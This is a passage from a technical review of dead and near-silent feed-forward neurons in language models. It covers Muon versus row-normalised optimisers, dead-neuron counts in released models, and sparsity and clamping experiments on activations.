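Suppose three neurons read a stream with two entries, and their momentum rows are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (0.1, 0). The columns of this matrix are perpendicular, so the polar factor rescales each column to length 1. The updates are about (0.999, 0), (0, 1) and (0.033, 0). The third neuron's leverage is 0.0011, within the bound of 0.1²/2² = 0.0025, and its update is about 30 times smaller than the other two. With steady gradients, AdamW would move the first and third neurons by about the same amount.

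The bound barely restricts the update when σ is small. If the rows are (3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 0.1), σ is 0.1 and the bound is 1. The third neuron now gets a full update of (0, 1), while the first two get (0.707, 0) each. A small gradient therefore leads to a small update only if other neurons have much larger gradients in the same directions.

The bound also doesn't explain why a neuron's gradient becomes small in the first place. It shows that Muon can preserve an existing imbalance between neurons' gradients. Dewulf and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop in which a neuron with small updates learns slowly and contributes little to the output, so its gradients stay small.

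A smooth gate protects against flat slopes, but it may not stop neurons from dying, because their weights can still become small. *Dead Directions* (2026) shows that if a SwiGLU neuron's gate, input and output weights all shrink by a factor t, its output shrinks by about t³. At a tenth of their original size, the weights produce about a thousandth of the output, and each weight's gradient falls to about a hundredth. The gate's pre-activation is then close to zero, where SiLU's slope is 0.5, so the gradients are small because of the weights and not because the curve is flat. It is unclear how many of the dead neurons under Muon have small weights, since a gate far in its negative tail can also make activations small.

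### Training with balanced rows

To test their explanation, Dewulf and colleagues compared Muon with U-NorMuon, a variant that rescales the rows of each tall update matrix to the same length. They trained SwiGLU models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each.

Under Muon, the leverage scores formed two clusters, one near the average n/m and one near zero. Under U-NorMuon, they were all close to the average, and there were no dead neurons. The distributions changed little after an unstable period at the start of training.

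Squared ReLU gave similar results. Under Muon, the neurons with the lowest leverage collapsed early and never recovered, while U-NorMuon again kept all neurons active. Row normalisation can't enlarge an update that is exactly zero, so the neurons it kept active must still have had some gradient. This suggests that small updates started the decline, even though squared ReLU can produce exact zeros.

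The dead neurons seem to have had little effect on the models' performance. At 340 million parameters, U-NorMuon lowered the validation loss from 2.591 to 2.561 but hardly changed average accuracy on eight benchmarks. Dewulf and colleagues also tested their own optimiser, Aurora, which alternates between equalising the rows and computing the polar factor so that the update nearly satisfies both conditions.

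| Optimiser | Dead neurons | Average accuracy, 340M | Average accuracy, 1.1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | a distinct cluster | 45.6% | 56.0% |
| U-NorMuon | none | 45.8% | 55.5% |
| Aurora | none | 46.4% | 57.2% |

U-NorMuon and Aurora both prevent neuron death, but only Aurora clearly beats Muon at 1.1 billion parameters. Some of Aurora's advantage must therefore come from something other than preventing neuron death, perhaps from staying closer to the polar factor. But its advantage over Muon also grew with the number of neurons per layer, as expected if Muon leaves more neurons unused in wider layers.

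Zhang and Lin (2026), in *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, give another reason not to assume that balanced updates improve training. They prove that in the worst case, row normalisation multiplies the number of steps needed by a factor proportional to the number of rows. In their example, one neuron's gradient row is m times as large as each of the others, where m is the number of neurons. Muon's update points in the same direction as this gradient, but with 100 neurons, normalising the update's rows reduces its cosine similarity with the gradient from 1 to about 0.2. In their experiments, row normalisation was slower on artificial problems of this kind but faster in language-model training, and they do not explain why.

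### Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2

Dewulf and colleagues then looked for dead neurons in two released models whose developers had used Muon. They froze each model's weights, ran text through it and accumulated gradient momentum for 1,000 steps. They counted a neuron as dead on a dataset if it met both of these conditions:

- its row leverage was below 1% of the average in both the gate and the up projection
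- its root-mean-square activation was below 5% of the median for its layer

They chose these thresholds because those values identified the dead neurons in their own training runs. Most neurons met both conditions or neither, but some in later layers had low leverage and large activations.

Rnj-1 is an 8.3-billion-parameter GeGLU model from Essential AI. About 5,630 of its 524,288 neurons (1.1%) were dead, mostly in the early layers. In each layer beyond layer ten, fewer than 0.1% of neurons were dead. The model has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons, so even if all its dead neurons were in one layer, they would make up only 34% of it, well below the 70% that Voita and colleagues found in parts of OPT-66B.

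Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 33.4 billion parameters, and it uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Its first feed-forward layer is dense and has 8,192 neurons, of which about 2,340 (28.6%) were dead. Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in the experts, as they had expected, because each expert has fewer neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so its rows should get equal updates.

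Either matrix shape or position could explain the difference within Laguna, because its only dense layer is also its first. Rnj-1's later layers are also dense but have almost no dead neurons, so a tall matrix isn't enough to produce them. Laguna's first few expert layers are more informative, because a dense model might have dead neurons at that depth.

Dewulf and colleagues repeated the counts on web text, a second set of filtered web text, mathematics and code. In both models, over 99% of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were dead on all of them. They conclude that these neurons contribute little to the models' computation in general, rather than being specialised for a type of text that was missing.

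Some of the dead neurons might still be detectors for rare tokens. Suppose a neuron fires with strength 3 on one token in 10,000 and is otherwise silent. Its root-mean-square activation is 3 × √(1/10,000) = 0.03. If the median for its layer is 1, the neuron is below the 5% limit, and because it rarely fires, its gradients may be small too. Comparing datasets would miss a detector for a token that is rare everywhere, though it would reveal one for a word common in code but rare elsewhere. Looking at each dead neuron's largest activations would be a simple check.

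The researchers describe their results for released models as preliminary. They knew of no Muon-trained model with public training data, so they used other text. They also measured gradients only after training, when a small gradient may mean that a neuron has already learned a stable feature. The activation condition should exclude many such neurons, possibly including the later-layer neurons with low leverage and large activations. The researchers suspect that the share of dead neurons depends strongly on model size and the scale of the initial weights, which would make it risky to apply these percentages to other models.

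### Early layers again, for a different reason

The dead neurons in Rnj-1 and Laguna are in early layers, as in OPT, but "dead" has a different meaning. Unlike a dead neuron in OPT, one in Rnj-1 can have a nonzero activation on every token, as long as its activations and gradients are small relative to the rest of its layer. Counting exact zeros would probably find none of them.

The causes also differ. Meta trained OPT with AdamW, so Muon can't have caused its dead neurons. A ReLU neuron that never fires has no gradient for AdamW to scale up. A neuron that dies under Muon can still have a small gradient, but Muon doesn't scale it up enough. A smooth activation function prevents the zero gradient, at least outside its flat tail, and row normalisation corrects the scaling in Muon.

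It is less clear why both problems occur mainly in early layers. Voita and colleagues proposed that OPT's early layers have more neurons than they need, and this could also explain the pattern under Muon. If an early layer needs only a limited set of directions, many neurons' gradients would overlap, and those with the smallest gradients would have low leverage. Dewulf and colleagues did not test this. A first step would be to compare the singular values of the momentum in early and late layers.

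### Counts in models trained with AdamW

*Aurora* compares Muon only with other optimisers of the same family, so it can't show whether AdamW would have produced fewer dead neurons in the same SwiGLU model. The closest available figures come from *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025), a study of storing weights at lower precision. It counts dead neurons in the first, middle and last layers of several models, using questions, film reviews and online comments. A neuron counts as dead if its activation is exactly zero on all the text for ReLU, or always between −0.1 and 0.1 for other activation functions.

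| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SwiGLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SwiGLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SwiGLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These figures are for 16-bit precision, and lower precision hardly changed them. The study does not name the optimisers, but Meta trained Llama 2 with AdamW. Llama 2's 0.05% is only five or six neurons in a layer of 11,008.

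The result for Phi-2 is far higher than the 0.1% that Neptune reported for a tiny GPT-2, and close to the figure for OPT-6.7B. Many GELU neurons in the first layer evidently stay almost inactive on this text. But the text is narrow, so some of these neurons may respond to code or other material that it lacks.

Singh and Sajjad suggest that SiLU explains the low counts in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but their threshold may explain part of the difference. GELU's output stays within 0.1 of zero for inputs below about −1.5, while SiLU's does so only below about −3.5. A GELU neuron whose pre-activation is always −2 outputs −0.05 and counts as dead, but a SiLU gate with the same pre-activation outputs −0.24 and counts as alive. The test also uses the output of the activation function, which in a SwiGLU neuron is the gate value before multiplication by the input reading. It can therefore miss neurons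 whose gates never open. There could be many of these, because according to *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025), about 70% of the inputs to SiLU in LLaMA-2 are negative.

The 0.05% in Llama 2 and the 28.6% in Laguna are not directly comparable either. A neuron in Llama counts as alive if its gate value exceeds 0.1 anywhere in the text, whereas the test for Laguna uses average activations, so a neuron can count as dead despite occasional larger ones. Running the *Aurora* test on Llama-2-7B would give a much better idea of whether Muon is responsible, although the models would still differ in data and architecture. The test would require only the released weights, some text and the gradients from 1,000 batches.

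Neurons can still die in gated models trained with AdamW. Cetin and colleagues used AdamW to train models with ReLU gates and an activation penalty, and over 30% of the neurons died.

Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *Stochastic activations* that SiLU helps under AdamW. They trained gated models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and varied the gate's activation function separately for negative and positive inputs. In one version, they switched randomly between SiLU and ReLU for negative inputs, then used only ReLU for the last 5% of training. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

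| Gate function in training | Gate function in the final model | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| SiLU for positive inputs only | same | 2.151 | 2.033 |
| Random mixture, then ReLU | ReLU | 2.138 | 1.992 |
| SiLU for negative inputs only | same | 2.124 | 1.980 |
| SiLU | SiLU | 2.122 | 1.974 |

Almost all of SiLU's advantage over ReLU came from its behaviour for negative inputs. Negative outputs may be useful in themselves, or the gradient may let neurons with closed gates keep learning. The final model from the random mixture outputs exact zeros for closed gates, yet it keeps more than half of SiLU's advantage at both sizes. Much of the benefit therefore seems to arise during training, as one would expect if the gradient keeps neurons from dying. But training with SiLU alone and then switching to ReLU did no better than using ReLU from the start,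 so the model apparently also needs exact zeros earlier in training.

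## Interventions: what breaks when small or negative activations are set to zero

Activation counts and weights can show that a neuron looks silent, but not whether the model needs its output. A more direct test is to set the small outputs of nearly silent GELU and SwiGLU neurons to zero in a trained model. If those outputs have no effect, the model's performance should not change.

Szatkowski and colleagues zeroed the smallest activations on each token and found that many models can lose more than half of their activations with almost no loss of accuracy. Kong and colleagues zeroed the negative pre-activations of selected neurons and found that doing this to only 1% of neurons can severely damage a model's grammar. These results seem to conflict.

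### The top-p rule

For each token, the top-p rule ranks a layer's activations by absolute value. It keeps the largest ones until their absolute values add up to at least a share p of the total, and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has eight neurons with activations of 5, −2.5, 1.2, −0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.1. Their absolute values add up to 10, so at p = 0.85 the rule has to keep activations whose absolute values total at least 8.5. The two largest add up to 7.5 and the three largest to 8.7, so the rule keeps three neurons and zeroes five, a sparsity of 62.5%. If all eight activations had an absolute value of 1.25, the rule would keep seven and the sparsity would be only 12.5%.

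The rule does not depend on an activation's sign, so it keeps the activation of −2.5 in the first case. It also does not depend on the length of each neuron's output vector.

Szatkowski and colleagues applied the same p to every layer and measured accuracy on nine tasks, including science questions, commonsense reasoning and trivia. They did not retrain the models. Their main measure is critical sparsity, the highest share of zeros at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original performance.

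### Critical sparsity in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Szatkowski and colleagues applied the rule separately to several vectors in the feed-forward layer. The table gives each vector's critical sparsity in the pretrained models, as a percentage.

| Model | Final activation | Gate value | Input reading | Layer input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6 | 28.5 | 39.7 | 34.6 |
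| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6 | 25.5 | 37.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 46.5 | 17.2 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 50.5 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.2 | 39.6 | 43.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.7 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 47.4 |
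| Qwen2.5 32B | 65.7 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 54.1 |

In every model, one can safely zero a larger share of final activations than of any other value tested. Zeroing the gate value, the input reading or their product (the final activation) removes the neuron's whole contribution on that token, so the first three columns differ only in how neurons are chosen for removal. In Llama 3.1 8B, one can safely remove 52% of neurons when ranking them by the product but only 28% when ranking them by the gate value, so a small gate value is a poor sign that a neuron contributes little.

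The last column is a useful comparison because the layer's input has not yet passed through the layer's activation function. About as many entries can be set to zero in the input as in the gate values, and often more. So being able to set a quarter or half of a model's gate values to zero does not show that the smooth activation function has switched those neurons off. Any long vector with many small entries may be similarly robust.

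Larger models generally tolerate more zeros. In Gemma 3, the critical sparsity of the final activations rises with each increase in model size, from 50% to 74%. The trend is less regular in Qwen2.5, where the 3B model tolerates more zeros than the 32B model. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute such exceptions to uneven changes in depth and width between model sizes. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raises critical sparsity to 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 62% for Llama 3.1 8B, but lowers it to 60% for Qwen2.5 3B.

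They describe their results as a lower bound, since a rule adapted to each layer might remove more. To find the 70% they could leave out in LLaMA-2 7B, Zhang and colleagues used a ranking that included the length of the output vectors. The models and tasks differ, but the better ranking may explain part of the gap between the two results.

Like other sparsity figures, these percentages don't measure how many neurons are dead. A neuron that the rule dropped on every token would be a good candidate for a dead one, but the published averages don't show how many of these there are.

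### Neurons with structure below zero

Kong and colleagues selected neurons by the shape of their pre-activation distribution. They ran Wikipedia text through a model, recorded each neuron's pre-activations and rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated the Wasserstein distance from a standard bell curve, which is how far the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Wasserstein neurons are those with the largest distances, usually the top 1% or so in each layer. In gated models, the distance is calculated from the gate reading.

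These neurons tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. Kong and colleagues measured this by dividing the difference between two pre-activations by the difference between the two input vectors, after rescaling both. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% by this ratio and the top 1% by Wasserstein distance are largely the same neurons.

The example neurons from OPT-1.3B and Pythia 1.4B are both Wasserstein neurons from each model's second feed-forward layer. The irregular part of the distribution is mainly above zero in the OPT neuron and below zero in the Pythia neuron.

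This difference fits their activation functions. ReLU turns both −0.8 and −3 into zero, so separating two inputs below zero doesn't change a ReLU neuron's output. GELU turns them into about −0.17 and −0.004, so the difference still reaches later layers. But GELU can also give different inputs nearly the same output. Pre-activations of −0.25 and −1.5, which lie on opposite sides of its minimum, both give about −0.10.

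Kong and colleagues formed 1,000 random pairs of tokens and looked at the ten that the Pythia neuron separated most strongly relative to the similarity of their inputs. In eight of these pairs, both pre-activations were negative, so a count based on sign would not distinguish the two tokens. The pairs mostly involved function words, such as "for" and "the".

Two neurons are too few to establish a general difference between ReLU and GELU models, and OPT and Pythia also differ in position encoding and training data. The strength of the pattern also varies among models with smooth activation functions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the most strongly separated pairs usually have one positive and one negative value, though pairs with two negative values are more common in early layers than in later ones.

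### Clamping 1% of neurons

To test whether models use these negative values, Kong and colleagues clamped them, replacing every negative pre-activation z of the chosen neurons with zero. In a SwiGLU model, this amounts to giving those neurons a ReLU gate without retraining. Clamping 1% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B affects about 143 of 14,336 per layer.

Clamping 2% of the neurons doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and clamping 5% doubled it in Qwen3 8B. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen neurons had a much smaller effect.

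A rise in perplexity could just mean that the model has become worse at everything. The researchers therefore made a control for each model by clamping the neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding more until perplexity rose as much as it had when they clamped the top 1%. In the benchmark tests, this took 40% of all neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

The grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE, are collections of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is almost identical but wrong. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP covers many kinds of grammar, while TSE concentrates on dependencies such as subject-verb agreement. The "other tasks" rows average the published scores on eight tests of reasoning, knowledge and reading.

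| Model | Test | Intact | Top 1% clamped | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| | TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% |
| | Other tasks | 73.8% | 69.9% | 63.3% |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 82.8% |
| | TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% |
| | Other tasks | 73.2% | 72.3% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| | TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |
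| | Other tasks | 74.9% | 72.9% | 73.2% |

On TSE, Llama's and Mistral's scores fell almost to chance, while clamping a random 1% of neurons changed them by at most 0.3 points. The matched controls left grammar intact in these two models but hurt performance on the other tasks more. Kong and colleagues conclude that the negative values of Wasserstein neurons are especially important for syntax. The evidence from Qwen is weaker because its grammar performance fell less and both interventions hurt performance on the other tasks about equally.

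Early layers were the most sensitive. Clamping Wasserstein neurons in only the first four of Llama's 32 layers increased errors by 20% on words such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative context. OPT's dead neurons and token detectors are also in the first half of the network, so it is particularly risky to assume that an early neuron in a GELU or SwiGLU model is inactive when its pre-activation is negative.

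It is less clear whether the intervention removes information or just a constant. Setting a neuron's negative outputs to zero shifts the residual stream even if the neuron acts only as a bias and carries no information about the text. Replacing those outputs with their average for each neuron instead of zero would help separate the two effects.

Kong and colleagues also reversed the sign of the negative outputs of 2% of neurons, and perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277. They take this as evidence that the sign carries information. But reversing an output changes it twice as much as zeroing it, and also reverses any constant part. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the model depends on these outputs, but not strong evidence that it depends on how they vary.

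### Size is a better guide than sign

Szatkowski and colleagues removed activations that were small on a given token, whether positive or negative, while Kong and colleagues removed everything that the chosen neurons contribute with a closed gate, including large activations. For example, a SwiGLU neuron with a gate reading of −1.28 and an input reading of 10 has an activation of about −2.8. The top-p rule would probably keep this activation, but clamping removes it.

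In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing 52% of activations, chosen for their small magnitude, reduced performance by at most 1%. The matched control clamped 40% of the model's neurons, so it zeroed at most 40% of activations, yet average accuracy on the eight other tasks fell by 14% relative to the intact model. The two task sets differ but have seven tasks in common. Negative gate readings therefore matter in ordinary neurons too, though each of these neurons matters much less than a Wasserstein neuron.

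Critical sparsity can also hide damage, because a model might keep 99% of its average performance and still lose a specific ability. Clamping 1% of Mistral's neurons lowered its TSE score by 30 points but its average on the eight other tasks by only 1.3%, close to the loss that critical sparsity allows. Szatkowski and colleagues did not include a grammar test. They found that critical sparsity varies considerably from task to task, which is another reason not to treat the average as proof that the removed activations did nothing.

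Most small activations seem dispensable for most purposes, but a small minority of neurons have important negative activations. Models trained with ReLU gates from the start perform almost as well as SwiGLU models, so language models don't need negative activations in general. But a model trained with a smooth activation function can come to depend on them, and setting them to zero after training then harms the model.

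It is therefore reasonable to describe a neuron with a smooth activation function as off on a token if its contribution is small compared with the rest of its layer, but not just because its pre-activation is negative. To count as dead, the neuron must make a contribution that is dispensable on every token. One could test this by replacing the neuron's output with its average over a large corpus, both individually and together with other candidates, then measuring overall loss and specific abilities such as grammar. The neurons that *Aurora* classifies as dead in Rnj-1 and Laguna-XS.2 would be good candidates.

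### Switching off neurons that detect tokens or phrases

No published experiment seems to have switched off a set of neurons that pass the OPT test for token detectors, in OPT or any other model. Voita and colleagues did not switch off any of the detectors they found.

Some Wasserstein neurons may be token detectors. In Pythia 1.4B, one mainly separates "and" from other tokens, and another responds selectively to determiners such as "the". But clamping would preserve most of a typical detector's function. If a GELU neuron's pre-activation is 3 on its trigger and −3 elsewhere, clamping doesn't change its response to the trigger and only moves its output on other tokens from −0.004 to 0.

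In the closest experiment on whole neurons, Nandan and colleagues zeroed the universal neurons of GPT-2 small and found by far the largest effect in the first layer. Token detectors may account for part of this effect, since Gurnee and colleagues had found many of them among the universal neurons in GPT-2's first two layers. But Nandan and colleagues removed all types of universal neuron together and left separate tests of each family to future work.

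Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, removed individual weights instead of neurons. They searched Pythia and GPT-2 models for a small set of weights that can predict the next token from the current one alone, with nearly all other weights set to zero. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings were enough to closely reproduce these predictions. The largest share of these weights was in the first feed-forward layer, and removing them from the full model made its predictions much worse.

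This suggests that GELU models depend on their early feed-forward layers to process the current token. Token detectors may not be responsible, however, because the selected weights can be spread over many neurons that each respond to many tokens.

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) studies a neuron in Pythia 70M that is active on German text. Fixing the neuron's activation at its average on English text removes the German signal but preserves any constant output that other parts of the model rely on. This raised loss on German text by over 10% and more than doubled it on a selection of German three-token sequences. Most of the increase on these sequences was indirect, because later neurons help predict how the sequences continue only if the German neuron is active.

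The German neuron detects a language, not a phrase, and the researchers chose sequences on which it had a large effect. They found 229 neurons that distinguished German from English well at some point in training, but removing most of them one at a time had no noticeable effect on loss. A neuron can therefore be an accurate detector even if the model doesn't depend on it.

The effect of removing a neuron also depends on model size. In their 2023 study of Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues set a single French-detecting neuron to zero, and loss on French text rose by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If token detectors behave similarly, removing one from OPT-66B would probably have too small an effect to measure except on the tokens that trigger it.

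Two other ablation studies, *Distributed Specialization* (2025) and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), switch off last-layer neurons that influence how likely a model is to predict rare or common tokens next. These neurons do not detect the current token.

### Switching off neurons that respond to the first position

The closest test for positional neurons is in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). In Llama 2, a SwiGLU model, the first token's vector becomes extremely long in an early layer, and later attention layers give that token a very large share of their attention. When the researchers zeroed the outputs of the neurons that add the longest vectors at the first token, that token's vector became much shorter.

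They also found that the same neurons become active when a text repeats one token hundreds of times. Attention produces a weighted average of vectors, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector. After the first attention layer, a token that follows a long run of copies of itself therefore looks almost like a token with nothing before it. Zeroing the neurons also shortened the vectors of these repeated tokens.

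The first-position neurons in Llama 2 also respond to long runs of ordinary words, so they can't be simple token detectors, such as detectors for the marker that begins each text. They seem to respond to a signal that normally occurs only at the first position.

A SwiGLU model can therefore have neurons that respond to the start of a text and have a large effect there. The experiment does not cover neurons that switch at position 1,000 or oscillate along the text, and no one seems to have ablated either kind in any model. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) removes position-related neurons from Llama 3 8B, but "position" there means a letter's place within a word.

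The ten oscillatory neurons in OPT-125M would be easy to test first, and the choice of replacement value would matter more for them than for token detectors. A detector that fires on one token in 10,000 has an average activation close to zero, so replacing its output with the average is almost the same as setting it to zero. A positional neuron with an activation of 3 at half of all positions and 0 at the rest has an average of 1.5. Setting it to zero changes its output only where it was active, while setting it to 1.5 removes the positional signal everywhere and keeps its average contribution.
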